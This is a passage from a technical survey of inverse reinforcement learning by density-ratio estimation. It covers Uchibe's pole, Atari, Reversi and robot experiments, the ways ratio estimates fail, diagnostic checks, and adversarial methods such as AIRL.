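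Uchibe computed the optimal policy for each estimated cost function and measured how much probability it gave to actions in a separate test set. He argues that comparing the estimated and true costs directly is inappropriate because many cost functions fit the same behaviour. The two ratio methods, based on LSCDE and logistic regression, performed about equally well and better than the other methods. OptV and maximum-entropy IRL were especially poor with small samples. Relative-entropy IRL, which learns from whole trajectories, was also worse with small samples but almost matched the ratio methods as the samples grew.

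OptV again had to estimate the system's dynamics and approximate its integrals by sampling, so the experiment confirms the result under similar conditions but does not remove the main objection to it. The result for relative-entropy IRL suggests that much of the ratio methods' advantage came from using small samples more efficiently.

In their 2017 patent application, Uchibe and Doya repeated the pole task with the one-stage method. They report that this method recovered the observed policies better than the two-stage method, maximum-entropy IRL, relative-entropy IRL and OptV, even with few samples.

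The ratio route had a smaller advantage on Objectworld, a standard grid-world test for methods that learn nonlinear rewards. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (Uchibe, 2016) describes its results there as comparable to those of earlier model-based methods, with less computation.

### Six Atari games

In his 2017 paper on deep inverse reinforcement learning, Uchibe applied the one-stage method to six Atari games: Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Three people played the games, producing 1.5 million frames. The uncontrolled sample came from random actions taken in the states these players had reached.

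Uchibe did not include OptV in the comparison. He also left out deep maximum-entropy IRL, because solving the control problem after every update would have taken too long. The likelihood method he tested was PI_LOC (Path Integral with Local Optimality), which Kalakrishnan and colleagues published in 2013. It weights each trajectory by the exponential of its total discounted reward, then looks for the reward that maximizes the weight of the players' trajectories relative to a set of baseline trajectories. The sum over baseline trajectories approximates the partition function.

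Uchibe then trained new agents by ordinary reinforcement learning. Their networks represented the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, so he could initialize them with the value function inferred from the players. He also varied the reward, which let him test the inferred reward and the inferred value function separately.

| Reward in training | Initial value function | What the run tests |
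|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward | Zero | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Game's own reward | Inferred from players | Whether the inferred values speed up learning |
| Inferred by the ratio method | Zero | Whether the inferred reward alone leads to good play |
| Inferred by the ratio method | Inferred from players | Both inferred functions together |
| Inferred by PI_LOC | Zero | The likelihood rival's reward |

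He ran each setting ten times, for up to 100 training periods of 250,000 frames. He also trained a program to copy the players' actions directly.

Agents that combined the game's own reward with the inferred value function performed best in all six games, and they learned much faster than agents that started from zero. However, this combination does not use the inferred reward. Uchibe notes that starting from an inferred value function is essentially equivalent to adding a shaping potential to the reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The result therefore shows that the inferred values help guide agents to promising states, but not that the method recovered what the players wanted.

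Training agents on the inferred reward is a better test of whether the method recovered the players' objective. These agents ended with lower scores than agents trained on the game's own reward, which Uchibe attributes to the players' imperfect play. Agents that also used the inferred value function scored slightly above the human players in Enduro and Seaquest, which suggests that the method learned more than the players' moves. But a player may want to survive, explore or finish quickly as well as score points. An agent trained on an accurate estimate of that player's objective could score lower than one trained on the game's own reward, so the score alone cannot measure how well the method recovered the objective.

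PI_LOC performed extremely poorly. Uchibe suggests that the total reward of a long trajectory varies too much for the method to estimate it from a few trajectories. Discounting would make the problem worse. With γ = 0.99, a state 460 steps into a trajectory has only 1% of the weight of the first state, so PI_LOC learns almost nothing from late play. The ratio method and OptV both give every transition the same weight, which is an advantage over PI_LOC for long recordings.

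### Reversi

Reversi is a board game in which players try to end with the most pieces on an 8-by-8 board. It is simple enough to allow a comparison with deep maximum-entropy IRL. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduced this method, which represents the reward with a neural network and needs a model of the game.

Uchibe collected the controlled transitions from the winners of games between three programs. One moved at random. The other two scored each board with a weighted sum over its squares, plus random noise to make the games vary. People had set one program's weights by hand, and an evolutionary algorithm had found the other's.

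Estimating the reward took 4.5 hours with the ratio method, 38.5 hours with Wulfmeier and colleagues' method and 1.7 hours with PI_LOC. PI_LOC was quicker because it estimates neither the value function nor the start-state term.

New agents that used both the inferred reward and the inferred value function learned fastest and won most often. An agent that used the game's own reward and the inferred value function needed about 30,000 games to beat the two skilled programs and 55,000 to beat a program trained to copy the winners. Among agents that started without an inferred value function, those using the ratio method's reward performed similarly to those using the reward from Wulfmeier and colleagues' method, and those using PI_LOC's reward did slightly worse. In this experiment, the ratio method matched a likelihood method in about an eighth of the time, without a model of the game.

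Agents trained on the game's own reward also lost to agents trained on the inferred rewards when both were still learning. Uchibe's explanation is that the game gives a reward only at the end (1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss), while the inferred rewards give information throughout. The inferred rewards therefore helped agents win sooner partly because they differed from the game's actual reward.

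Selecting the winners' transitions makes the objective harder to interpret. Suppose both players move at random, and write h(x) for one player's probability of winning from board x. By Bayes' rule, that player's transitions in the games it wins have density p(y|x)h(y)/h(x). The log ratio is then

ln[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] = ln h(y) − ln h(x).

This satisfies the ratio identity with γ = 1, V = ln h and no reward before the end of the game. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99, as Uchibe did, can fit it with a reward of about 0.01 × ln h(x) on every board. This reward is higher on boards with a better chance of winning, which would help a new agent learn to play, but the player who generated the data had no preference between boards. The experiment's controlled sample included any games that the random program won, so some of the inferred reward may come from selecting won games.

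The change of opponent may have had a similar effect. Winners in the controlled sample often faced a skilled program, while players in the uncontrolled sample always faced a random one. If the next state is the board after the opponent has replied, the log ratio counts the difference between these opponents as part of the winner's objective.

The two skilled programs each ranked boards by a known weighted sum. An experimenter could therefore record each program separately, without selecting winners, and check whether the inferred value function ranked the boards in the same order.

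### What prediction scores measure

For people and animals there is no true reward to compare with, so researchers judge an inferred objective by how well it predicts new behaviour. They compute the optimal controlled density for the inferred reward and calculate the average negative log-likelihood of transitions not used for fitting. A lower score means better predictions.

In the two-state world, the true objective has an expected score of 0.601 per transition, while the hypothesis that the agent is indifferent between A and B has an expected score of ln 2, or 0.693. An observer with enough data can therefore reject indifference. But an observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.5 also gets an expected score of 0.601, so more data from that world would not reveal the mistake.

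Data from the second two-state world, where this observer's predictions are wrong, can reveal the mistake, but only with a fair amount of it. The expected difference in score is about 0.029 per transition from B, and it takes around 270 such transitions for this difference to reach twice its standard error.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that an expert would take it. In the original environment, this reward leads an agent to reproduce the expert's policy. In several of the paper's experiments, the reward still encouraged the agent to mimic the expert after the environment had changed, and the agent failed to behave well. A reward can thus predict an expert's actions perfectly without separating what the expert wanted from how the expert had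 to act in one environment.

### People balancing poles

In the human pole-balancing experiment, each of the seven participants had 15 attempts with the long pole and 15 with the short one. Uchibe and Doya analysed the five who had succeeded, using 300 transitions to infer an objective and a separate set to test it. They report results for logistic regression and say that LSCDE and uLSIF gave similar results.

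The published prediction scores cover two people. For participant 4, the objective inferred from that person's own attempts with the long pole best predicted new long-pole data. For participant 7, the objective inferred from the long pole gave the best predictions for both poles, even beating the objective inferred from the short pole at predicting short-pole behaviour.

The result for participant 7 is the most interesting because the two poles respond differently to the same hand movement. A description of habits with the long pole would be less likely to carry over to the short one, so the result is some evidence that the method found a preference the person brought to both tasks. Alternatively, the long-pole data may have given a less noisy estimate. One person is not enough to decide between these explanations.

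Participant 5's results show how skill can be mistaken for preference. This person did poorly with the short pole, and the inferred objectives for the two poles differed considerably. The person more likely wanted to balance both poles and found the short one harder, but a model that assumes optimal behaviour cannot represent this.

Uchibe and Doya's experiment tests whether objectives inferred by the ratio route can predict human behaviour. It does not compare the two routes, because they did not report results for a likelihood method on these data. Their 2021 study of pole balancing uses a different design, in which the reference is a learning agent.

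### A robot driven by hand

The navigation task, in which a robot with a camera must approach a coloured object, did include OptV. In Uchibe's 2016 article, an experimenter drove the robot to its target by remote control 100 times, from four starting positions. The experimenter also drove it at random to collect the baseline data.

OptV and maximum-entropy IRL both failed to estimate the cost function well. Both needed a model of how the camera image would change and an estimate of the normalising constant based on that model. Uchibe therefore compared only relative-entropy IRL and two ratio methods, one based on LSCDE and one on logistic regression. The inferred reward for the features associated with the target was positive in all three. The experimenter had deliberately driven the robot to the target, so this was a basic check that the inferred reward had the right sign.

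These failures are the best evidence that the ratio route has a practical advantage on real, higher-dimensional data when the observer has no model. They do not show which step caused the failures. A poor model of the camera image could ruin OptV's estimate even if the algorithm computed every integral exactly.

Uchibe then used the reward from logistic regression to train the robot from a fifth starting position that was not in the data. The robot learned the route, and it learned faster when the inferred value function served as a shaping potential. Relative-entropy IRL does not estimate a value function, so it could not supply this potential. Uchibe and Doya later reported significantly better results with the one-stage method than with the two-stage method or relative-entropy IRL. According to Uchibe's slides, however, the estimated reward weights did not differ significantly. The faster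 learning could therefore have come mainly from the value function, even if the methods inferred largely the same objective.

### Worms and cars

Researchers have also used likelihood methods to study natural behaviour. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared *C. elegans* worms that had grown at a constant temperature with and without food. Well-fed worms tend to return to the temperature at which they grew, while starved worms avoid it. The inferred value functions suggested that fed worms use both the temperature and its rate of change. They combine two strategies, moving towards a preferred temperature and moving along a path of constant temperature. Starved worms appeared to use only the temperature.

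This problem suits the likelihood route. The state has only two numbers, so the normalising integral takes little computation, and the researchers could assume a simple model of the uncontrolled motion instead of collecting a sample of it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also studied worms that lacked particular temperature-sensing neurons. Removing neurons can test an inferred strategy in ways that a prediction score can't. If fed worms respond to changes in temperature, disabling the neurons that detect those changes should alter the part of the value function that depends on them. The result would still depend on the assumed uncontrolled motion, since a worm with missing neurons may also move differently when it has no goal.

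Prediction scores are even less informative for the car-probe data that Kohjima and colleagues analysed, which are position records that vehicles send as they travel. This is because their method has to estimate both the uncontrolled transition probabilities and the drivers' costs. If most cars turn onto a main road at some junction, even a perfect prediction score would not show whether the drivers like the road or would tend to turn there anyway.

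## Where ratio estimates become unreliable

Density-ratio estimation needs overlap between the controlled and uncontrolled samples. If they hardly overlap, the data put no upper limit on the ratio, but if they are nearly identical, chance variation hides the effect of control. Even with good overlap, a flexible network can memorise the samples, and small errors in the ratio can become large errors in the reward.

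### How the noise level determines overlap

In the continuous-motion model, a force u shifts the next state by u√h/σ standard deviations, and the KL divergence per step is u²h/(2σ²). For a torque of 10 newton-metres and a step of 0.01 seconds, the shift is 1/σ standard deviations. The KL divergence is then 0.03 nats at the simulated pole's noise level of σ = 4, and 312.5 nats at σ = 0.04.

Suppose an observer has 300 controlled and 300 uncontrolled transitions from the same start state and wants to estimate the slope of the log ratio, which measures how steeply γV rises with angular speed. The classifier has linear log odds, and OptV uses the exact p. The last two columns give the large-sample standard error as a percentage of the true slope.

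| σ | Shift in standard deviations | KL divergence (nats) | Best possible accuracy of a classifier | Classifier's error | OptV's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 55% | 33% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 69% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 84% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 98% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 0.04 | 25 | 312.5 | 100% | No finite estimate | 0.2% |

At σ = 4, both methods lack information. To reduce the error to 5%, OptV would need 6,400 controlled transitions, and the classifier would need about 13,000 of each kind.

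At σ = 0.04, the classifier fails for the opposite reason. If z is the distance from the uncontrolled mean in standard deviations, the true log odds are 25z − 312.5, but log odds of 2z − 25 also separate the samples perfectly. Their average loss is about one ten-billionth per transition, even though their slope is 12.5 times too low. A steeper slope always reduces the loss slightly, so the estimate depends on the penalty or on when training stops.

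OptV does well in the last row because it has a formula for p and can compute the normalising integral exactly. If it has to estimate the integral by drawing next states from p, it fails too. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ratio estimation across the sciences, reports that the number of samples needed for this kind of estimate grows exponentially with the KL divergence. That means about e⁸ (3,000) draws per start state at σ = 0.25, and an impossible 10¹³⁶ at σ = 0.04. The Metropolis–Hastings version of OptV has the same difficulty. If its chain starts at the observed next state, a candidate from p is accepted with probability of about e^−25 even when the assumed slope is only 1, so the chain never moves and any slope above 1 appears to fit.

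OptV's accuracy also depends on the assumed shape of p far from its mean. If the observer replaced the normal noise with noise that has exponential tails and the same standard deviation, the maximum-likelihood slope would be about 1.4 instead of 25. Three hundred uncontrolled transitions provide almost no evidence about p at 25 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which replacing a sample with a model avoids a sampling problem but makes the result depend on whether the model is correct, which measures of overlap cannot detect.

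An LMDP agent with moderate rewards would not produce such a gap. Its KL penalty in one step cannot exceed γ times the gain in expected next-state value from using π instead of p. With a reward of cos θ and γ of about 0.94, all values lie between −18 and 18, so the penalty is at most about 34 nats. A measured divergence of 312.5 nats suggests that the agent has much larger rewards, or that it has no KL penalty, as with a precise motor that pushes against very little noise.

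### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the failure of classifiers on widely separated samples the density chasm. They typically observed it when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. Their simplest example used two normal distributions, with standard deviations of one millionth and 1. The estimate was still far from the truth with 10,000 samples. The classifier had the correct form and only one unknown parameter, which they found by grid search, so neither a wrong model nor poor optimisation could explain the error. Over the range they tested, an exponential increase in the sample size reduced the error only linearly.

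The KL divergence in that example is about 13.3 nats, so 20 nats is a rough guide and not a safe limit. The table above shows that accuracy starts to decline at much smaller divergences.

*Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions* (Kitazawa, 2024) proves a lower bound on the error of a broad class of smooth estimators. For the root-mean-square error, the bound contains a factor of exp(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the denominator from the numerator, here KL(p‖π). This factor grows 665-fold between 1 and 14 nats, the range Kitazawa tested on five-dimensional data. The bound on the average absolute error has no exponential factor, and that error grew only mildly in the experiments.

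This bound is less worrying for inverse reinforcement learning than it looks, because it applies to the ratio rather than its logarithm. The bound grows in proportion to the ratio's typical size. If the true ratio is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) and the estimate is 10% too high, the ratio is off by about 2,200, but the log ratio is off by only about 0.1. Rhodes and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence of a problem, because they measured errors in a parameter of the log ratio.

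Divergences add up over time, so single transitions are easier to work with than trajectories. Chen and colleagues show that if the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, the mean square of the ratio for a whole trajectory is the one-step mean square raised to the power of the number of steps. For a constant torque of 10 at σ = 4, the one-step mean square is 1.06, and the mean square for a trajectory of 400 steps, or four seconds, is about 7 × 10¹⁰. This growth affects likelihood methods that reweight whole trajectories, but not OptV or the ratio route.

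A more basic failure occurs when the uncontrolled system never makes some transition that the agent makes. More data or a cap on the ratio cannot help, because no finite ratio exists. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as high variance, and recommend reporting bounds instead of a single estimate. An observer with a finite sample often can't tell a rare transition from an impossible one, but can still put a lower bound on the ratio. Suppose the agent makes some transition 30% of the time, and none of 300 uncontrolled transitions from similar states resembles it. Its uncontrolled probability is then below about 1% with 95% confidence, so the log ratio is at least about ln 30, or 3.4, and may be infinite.

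### Differences that have nothing to do with control

The classifier for pairs compares start states as well as next states. The KL divergence between the two samples of pairs is the divergence between their start states plus the average divergence per step, and the first term can be much larger. Suppose the starting angles are normally distributed, centered on upright with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians for the controlled transitions, and on hanging straight down with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians for the uncontrolled ones. The start states then contribute about 55 nats to the divergence, compared with 0.03 from the torque.

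The observer subtracts the start-state term to remove this difference, but this requires two classifiers to estimate density ratios across the same large gap between distributions. Any error in the start-state term enters the one-stage method's reward in full, with its sign reversed. The reward becomes a small difference between two large numbers, both poorly estimated.

OptV models next states given start states, so the transitions can start anywhere, as long as p is known there. If the observer estimated p from data in which the pole only hung down, OptV would have to extrapolate p to the upright position.

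An experimenter who can reset the system to any state can remove the mismatch by using the same start states for both samples, as in Uchibe's Atari experiment. Otherwise, the observer can discard transitions that start where only one sample has data, but the remaining data provide no information about the reward in those states.

The controlled and uncontrolled samples can also differ because they were simulated or recorded differently. Suppose a simulated angle has no noise of its own. The program that generates the uncontrolled sample updates the angle using only the old speed, while the program for the controlled sample also adds the torque's effect within the step, which is ½uh² or 0.0005 radians. A sufficiently precise classifier can then separate the samples perfectly. A new camera or a different smoothing filter could have the same effect on recordings of people. OptV is less sensitive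 to such artefacts because it does not compare the two samples, although a shift that changes the apparent next state can still bias V.

### Networks that memorise the samples

*Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2020) studies an overfitting problem called train-loss hacking. The least-squares loss is half the average squared ratio over the uncontrolled sample, minus the average ratio over the controlled sample. A flexible network can output 0 at every uncontrolled point and a large number M at every controlled point. The loss is then −M, which decreases without limit as M grows. The logistic loss cannot fall below zero, but it also keeps decreasing as the estimated ratios at the controlled points grow. The estimates can grow this way even if the true ratio is moderate, because two finite samples of continuous states almost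 never share a point.

Capping the output does not solve the problem, since the network then outputs the cap at every controlled point. Kato and Teshima instead assume an upper bound on the true ratio and choose a constant C smaller than 1 divided by that bound. This guarantees that p − Cπ is never negative, so the true average of the squared ratio under p is at least C times its average under π. Their loss isolates the difference between these two quantities and replaces it with zero whenever its sample estimate is negative, so lowering it further does not reduce the loss.

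They tested the correction on two normal distributions whose means differ by 1 in a single coordinate, with 1,000 samples from each. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated ratio. The last column uses the best setting of the correction for each row, which is harder to identify without knowing the true ratio.

| Dimensions | uLSIF | Network without correction | Network with correction |
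|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 2.69 | 1.27 |
| 30 | 1.79 | 3.72 | 1.49 |
| 50 | 1.79 | 8.72 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 4.85 | 1.63 |

For comparison, assuming that the distributions are identical, and so estimating a ratio of 1 everywhere, gives an error of e − 1, or 1.72, under the denominator's distribution. With 50 or more dimensions, uLSIF did no better than this, and the corrected network did only slightly better. The KL divergence is just 0.5 nats in every row, so the irrelevant dimensions caused the failure rather than a lack of overlap. With the loosest bound tested, the corrected network's error in 100 dimensions rose to 11.6.

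Dimension has a similar effect in Kitazawa's bounds, where the error shrinks as N^(−1/d), with N the size of the smaller sample and d the number of dimensions. Halving the squared error would take 64 times as much data for a pair of human pole-task states (12 numbers) and 8 times as much for one state (six numbers). Holzmann and Meister assume a smoother ratio, so their corresponding factors are smaller, at 16 and 5.7.

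The one-stage method limits memorisation by building the log odds from functions of single states, but its reward network can still memorise individual start states in the controlled sample. Using the same start states for both samples prevents this, because raising r(x) then raises the log odds of an uncontrolled pair as well as a controlled one, although the value network can still memorise next states.

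Direct likelihood estimation can overfit in the same way. If V is flexible enough, it can have a very narrow spike at each observed next state, which raises the likelihood while adding almost nothing to the normalising integral. Yamaguchi and colleagues' smoothness constraint on V prevents such spikes.

Milder overfitting makes a classifier overconfident. If all its log odds are 1.5 times too large, it still assigns every pair to the same sample, so its accuracy does not reveal the error. But the inferred reward and value function are also 1.5 times too large. In the two-state world, the observer would conclude that A is better than B by 1.5 instead of 1, and could mistake the excess for a lower control cost. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have documented overconfidence in simulation-based inference, which also uses classifiers to estimate ratios. One remedy is to fit a single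 multiplier for the log odds on held-out data, but this works only if the log odds are too large by the same factor everywhere.

### Penalties that flatten the ratio

A penalty on large weights reduces overfitting but biases the estimated ratios. Suppose uLSIF uses one function for each region of the state space, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. If a region contains a fraction H of the uncontrolled transitions, a penalty of λ multiplies its estimated ratio by H/(H + λ). With λ = 0.1, the estimate is 83% of the true ratio in a region with half the uncontrolled transitions, but only 33% in a region with 5% of them. This lowers the logarithm of the second region's estimate by 0.92 relative to the first's. The observer can therefore infer that a region is unattractive to the agent just because the uncontrolled system seldom goes there.

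An observer can reduce λ as the data accumulate, but Gruber, Holzleitner and colleagues (2024) show in *Overcoming Saturation in Density Ratio Estimation by Iterated Regularization* that the guaranteed error still shrinks at a limited rate. For a large class of penalised methods, including kernel versions of uLSIF and logistic regression, it shrinks no faster than the total sample size to the power −2/3, however smooth the ratio is. They call this limit saturation. It applies even when the densities are very similar, so better overlap does not remove it. A faster rate should be possible for some problems, including LMDPs with smooth value functions.

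One remedy is to fit the ratio several times, each time penalising the distance from the previous estimate instead of the distance from zero. In the example, the estimate for the sparse region rises from 33% of the true ratio to 56% after the second fit and 70% after the third. The iterated versions were more accurate on average on every benchmark dataset tested. The number of fits, up to ten in the experiments, must also be chosen, and too many fits bring back the noise the penalty was meant to suppress. The supporting theory covers kernel methods and infinitely wide networks but not deep learning in general.

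Gruber and colleagues point out that saturation also occurs in ordinary supervised learning. It probably affects OptV with a squared penalty on the weights of V as well.

### From an error in the ratio to an error in the reward

The states an agent avoids are the hardest to evaluate. If the reward in B is −5 instead of −1 in the two-state world with γ = 0.9, the values of A and B differ by 5, and the agent moves to B with probability 0.011. The true ratio for B is 0.022. On average, 300 controlled transitions include 3.3 moves to B. The table shows what an observer infers from different counts of these moves if half of the uncontrolled transitions go to each state.

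| Controlled moves to B | Estimated ratio for B | Log ratio | Inferred difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.047 | −3.06 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −3.91 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | No finite estimate |

The estimated ratios for B differ by at most 0.047, but the inferred rewards differ by more than 2, or have no finite value. About 3.6% of such recordings contain no move to B. Direct likelihood has the same problem because it uses the same counts. Without any moves to B, both methods need a penalty to return a finite reward, and the penalty determines how bad B appears.

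Estimating the ratio first and then taking its logarithm can also give an infinite log ratio for a transition the agent does make. uLSIF sets negative weights to zero, and if no remaining function covers a transition, its estimated ratio is exactly zero. The bell-shaped functions in *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation* never reach zero, but four widths from the centre they fall to e^−8 of their peak, so the estimated log ratio there is about −8 regardless of the true value. The second stage squares its errors, so one such transition can count as much as about 1,000 typical ones from the simulated pole. Logistic regression avoids the problem by estimating the logarithm directly.

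How an error spreads depends on which state it is tied to. Suppose the estimated log ratio is too high by a(x) + b(y), where a depends on the start state and b on the next state. The observer then infers

V̂(x) = V(x) + b(x)/γ and r̂(x) = r(x) + a(x) + b(x)/γ.

An error that depends on the start state affects only the estimated reward, while one that depends on the next state affects both the estimated reward and the estimated value. Suppose the estimated ratio is twice the true one whenever the simulated pole ends a step swinging fast. Then b is ln 2, or 0.69, and the observer overestimates both the value and the reward of fast swinging by 0.73. This is a large error, since the true reward ranges from −1 to 1.

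OptV reduces this kind of error because it computes the reward from the Bellman equation. If its value function is too high by δ(x), its reward is too high by approximately δ(x) − γ × (the average of δ at the next state). A pole that is swinging fast now will almost certainly still be swinging fast 0.01 seconds later, so δ is nearly the same in both terms and they mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.04 in the reward. An observer who uses density-ratio estimation and knows p can get the same benefit by recomputing r from V. The terms don't cancel this way if the error in V changes sharply within one step.

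### What the remedies cost

Rhodes and colleagues handle the density chasm by *telescoping*. They create a chain of intermediate datasets by gradually mixing points from one sample with points from the other, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and add up the log ratios. In the example with two normal distributions, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. In another test, with 320-dimensional data, it remained accurate at 80 nats.

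At σ = 0.04, an observer could divide the shift of 25 standard deviations into 25 steps of one standard deviation each. If each classifier had 300 fresh transitions from each side, the slope would have a standard error of about 2%, whereas a single classifier gave no finite estimate. Mixing the original 600 transitions does not provide fresh data, so the real error would differ. Errors from the classifiers also accumulate. The observer must choose how many intermediate datasets to use and how to create them, and must apply every classifier to transitions unlike those it was trained on. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this mismatch harmful in their experiments but call for further analysis.

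The chain is also hard to combine with the one-stage method, because log ratios between artificially mixed datasets need not have the form r(x) + γV(y) − V(x). The observer generally has to estimate them without imposing that form and fit the reward afterwards. Recordings from intermediate stages of learning could sometimes replace the mixtures. For any density m that is positive wherever π is, ln(π/p) equals ln(π/m) + ln(m/p), so recordings from a half-trained rat could link those from trained and untrained animals. Adversarial methods train a reference agent until its behaviour overlaps with the expert's.

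*Estimating the Density Ratio Between Distributions with High Discrepancy* replaces the chain with one classifier that distinguishes all the distributions at once. The paper also notes that an invertible change of coordinates leaves the ratio unchanged. Such a change can make the ratio easier for a network to represent, but it cannot create overlap, because it also leaves the KL divergence unchanged. Features that discard information can increase overlap, but they preserve the ratio only if the discarded information does not help identify which sample a transition came from. If the agent cares about the discarded information, the observer recovers a ratio averaged over it.

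*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) reports that estimates of the plain ratio can fall far below the true value where the denominator is close to zero, even for one-dimensional normal distributions. It uses a *relative ratio*, whose denominator is a mixture of both distributions. With the equal mixture used in the paper, the ratio for transitions is 2π/(π + p), which always lies between 0 and 2.

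However, the ratio identity needs the plain ratio, and converting back restores the instability. A plain ratio of 100 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.98. An error of 0.01 in the relative ratio changes the plain ratio to 66 or 199, and its logarithm from 4.6 to 4.2 or 5.3. With equal samples, the relative ratio is twice the probability that a logistic classifier gives to "controlled". The one-stage method therefore already works with a bounded quantity during training and gains little from this remedy.

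### Checks before interpreting a reward

An observer can detect many of these failures with transitions held back from training:

- **Accuracy.** If a classifier labels almost every pair correctly, the samples are too far apart for a reliable ratio. If its accuracy is close to 50%, either control has little effect on single steps or the classifier has missed it. Testing a classifier on start states alone shows how much of the separation comes from where the transitions begin.
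- **Distribution of the log ratios.** *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting the estimated log ratios of both samples as histograms. At σ = 4, a constant torque of 10 should give two histograms centred at 0.03 and −0.03, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. At σ = 0.04 their centres would be 625 apart.
- **Calibration.** After allowing for sample sizes, pairs with an estimated log ratio near 1 should be e, or about 2.7, times as common in the controlled sample as in the uncontrolled one. A smaller factor is a sign of overconfidence.
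- **Average ratio.** Kato and Teshima monitor the average estimated ratio over the denominator's sample. If it is near 0 instead of 1, the network may have memorised the samples.
- **Counts by region.** The observer should count how often the agent enters and leaves each region, and should not interpret rewards in regions with only a few visits.

Chemists and statisticians often use the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the ratios divided by the sum of their squares. With 300 uncontrolled transitions and a shift of two standard deviations, it is only about 5. It can be misleadingly high when overlap is worst, because an uncontrolled sample with no transitions in the region the agent favours contains no large ratios.

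Holzmann and Meister's estimator comes with a consistent estimate of its variance, which gives error bars for the ratio at individual points. An observer could use them to give uncertain log ratios less weight in the two-stage regression. The estimator also provides the derivatives of the ratio. Dividing the derivative with respect to the next state by γ times the ratio gives the slope of V. The estimator relies on nearby data, so it suits a pole with two state variables better than a camera image.

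Chen and colleagues list diagnostics as an open problem. Fields measure overlap in different ways, with no common standard for reporting it and no theory relating these measures to estimation error. They also note that the true ratio is almost never known for real data. An observer with a usable model of p can test an estimate more directly by simulating transitions from an agent with the inferred value function, using the same sample sizes and start states as in the real data, and repeating the whole analysis. If the reward inferred from the artificial data differs substantially from the original estimate, the data are too few or the method is too biased to support that estimate. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the artificial agent satisfies the assumptions of an LMDP and the real one may not.

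## When the reference is a learning agent or a base language model

In the ratio route, the observer collects the uncontrolled transitions once and never changes them. *Adversarial* methods replace them with data from a *learner*, a program that gradually learns to imitate the agent under observation, which this literature calls the expert. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) presents the approach as a repeated cycle of acting and density-ratio estimation. Each round has three steps:

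1. The learner acts in the environment and records what happens.
2. A classifier, or *discriminator*, learns to tell the learner's data from the expert's.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm retrains the learner on a reward computed from the classifier's output, which makes its behaviour harder to tell from the expert's.

### A reference that moves

The density ratio becomes easier to estimate as the learner improves, because its transitions overlap more with the expert's. Suppose the expert's control shifts the next state by 25 standard deviations. A classifier trained on 300 transitions from each sample gives no finite estimate of a shift that large. Once the learner produces a shift of 24 standard deviations, it is only one standard deviation from the expert, and the same classifier estimates that remaining distance with a standard error of about 10%. If the analyst knows the learner's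 own shift exactly, the standard error of the total shift is about 0.4%.

The drawback is that someone has to train the learner, which brings back the forward control problem that both OptV and the original logistic-regression method avoid. The learner also needs an environment to act in. An engineer can use a robot or a simulator, but a biologist who films worms would have to build a simulated worm first.

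The log ratio also now compares the expert with the learner instead of with the uncontrolled system. In the two-state world, the expert moves to A with probability 0.711. If the learner moves there with probability 0.65, the log ratios for A and B differ by 0.28, and the ratio identity with γ = 0.9 gives a reward difference of 0.31 instead of 1. The inferred reward shrinks as the learner improves, unless the observer adds the log ratio of the learner to the uncontrolled system, which contributes the missing 0.62 to the difference in log ratios.

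### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by using what the analyst knows about the learner. Its method, AIRL, requires the expert's actions. Write π_E(u|x) and π_L(u|x) for the probability densities of action u under the policies of the expert and the learner. AIRL restricts the classifier's log odds to

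r(x) + γV(y) − V(x) − ln π_L(u|x).

The learner is a neural network that outputs its own action probabilities, so the last term, ln π_L(u|x), is known. If the expert and the learner visit states equally often, the correct log odds are ln π_E(u|x) − ln π_L(u|x). The learner's term then cancels, and r(x) + γV(y) − V(x) must equal ln π_E(u|x) whatever the learner's policy is. The learner serves as the noise distribution in noise-contrastive estimation, and the analyst can calculate its density.

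Until the learner visits the same states as the expert, the correct log odds also contain the start-state term, ln[π_E(x)/π_L(x)]. AIRL has no separate function for this term, so it ends up in the reward. Retraining the learner gradually removes this error.

Adversarial training is also closely related to direct likelihood. If the learner is optimal for the current reward in every round, the gradient of AIRL's classifier matches the gradient of the likelihood of the expert's trajectories under a maximum-entropy model, with the learner's samples replacing an explicit calculation of the partition function. The AIRL paper criticises Uchibe's logistic-regression method for not retraining a policy between rounds, a step it says earlier work found crucial for performance. That earlier work, guided cost learning, needed good samples to approximate a partition function over trajectories. Uchibe's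 method has no such function, so the criticism applies to it only where overlap is poor.

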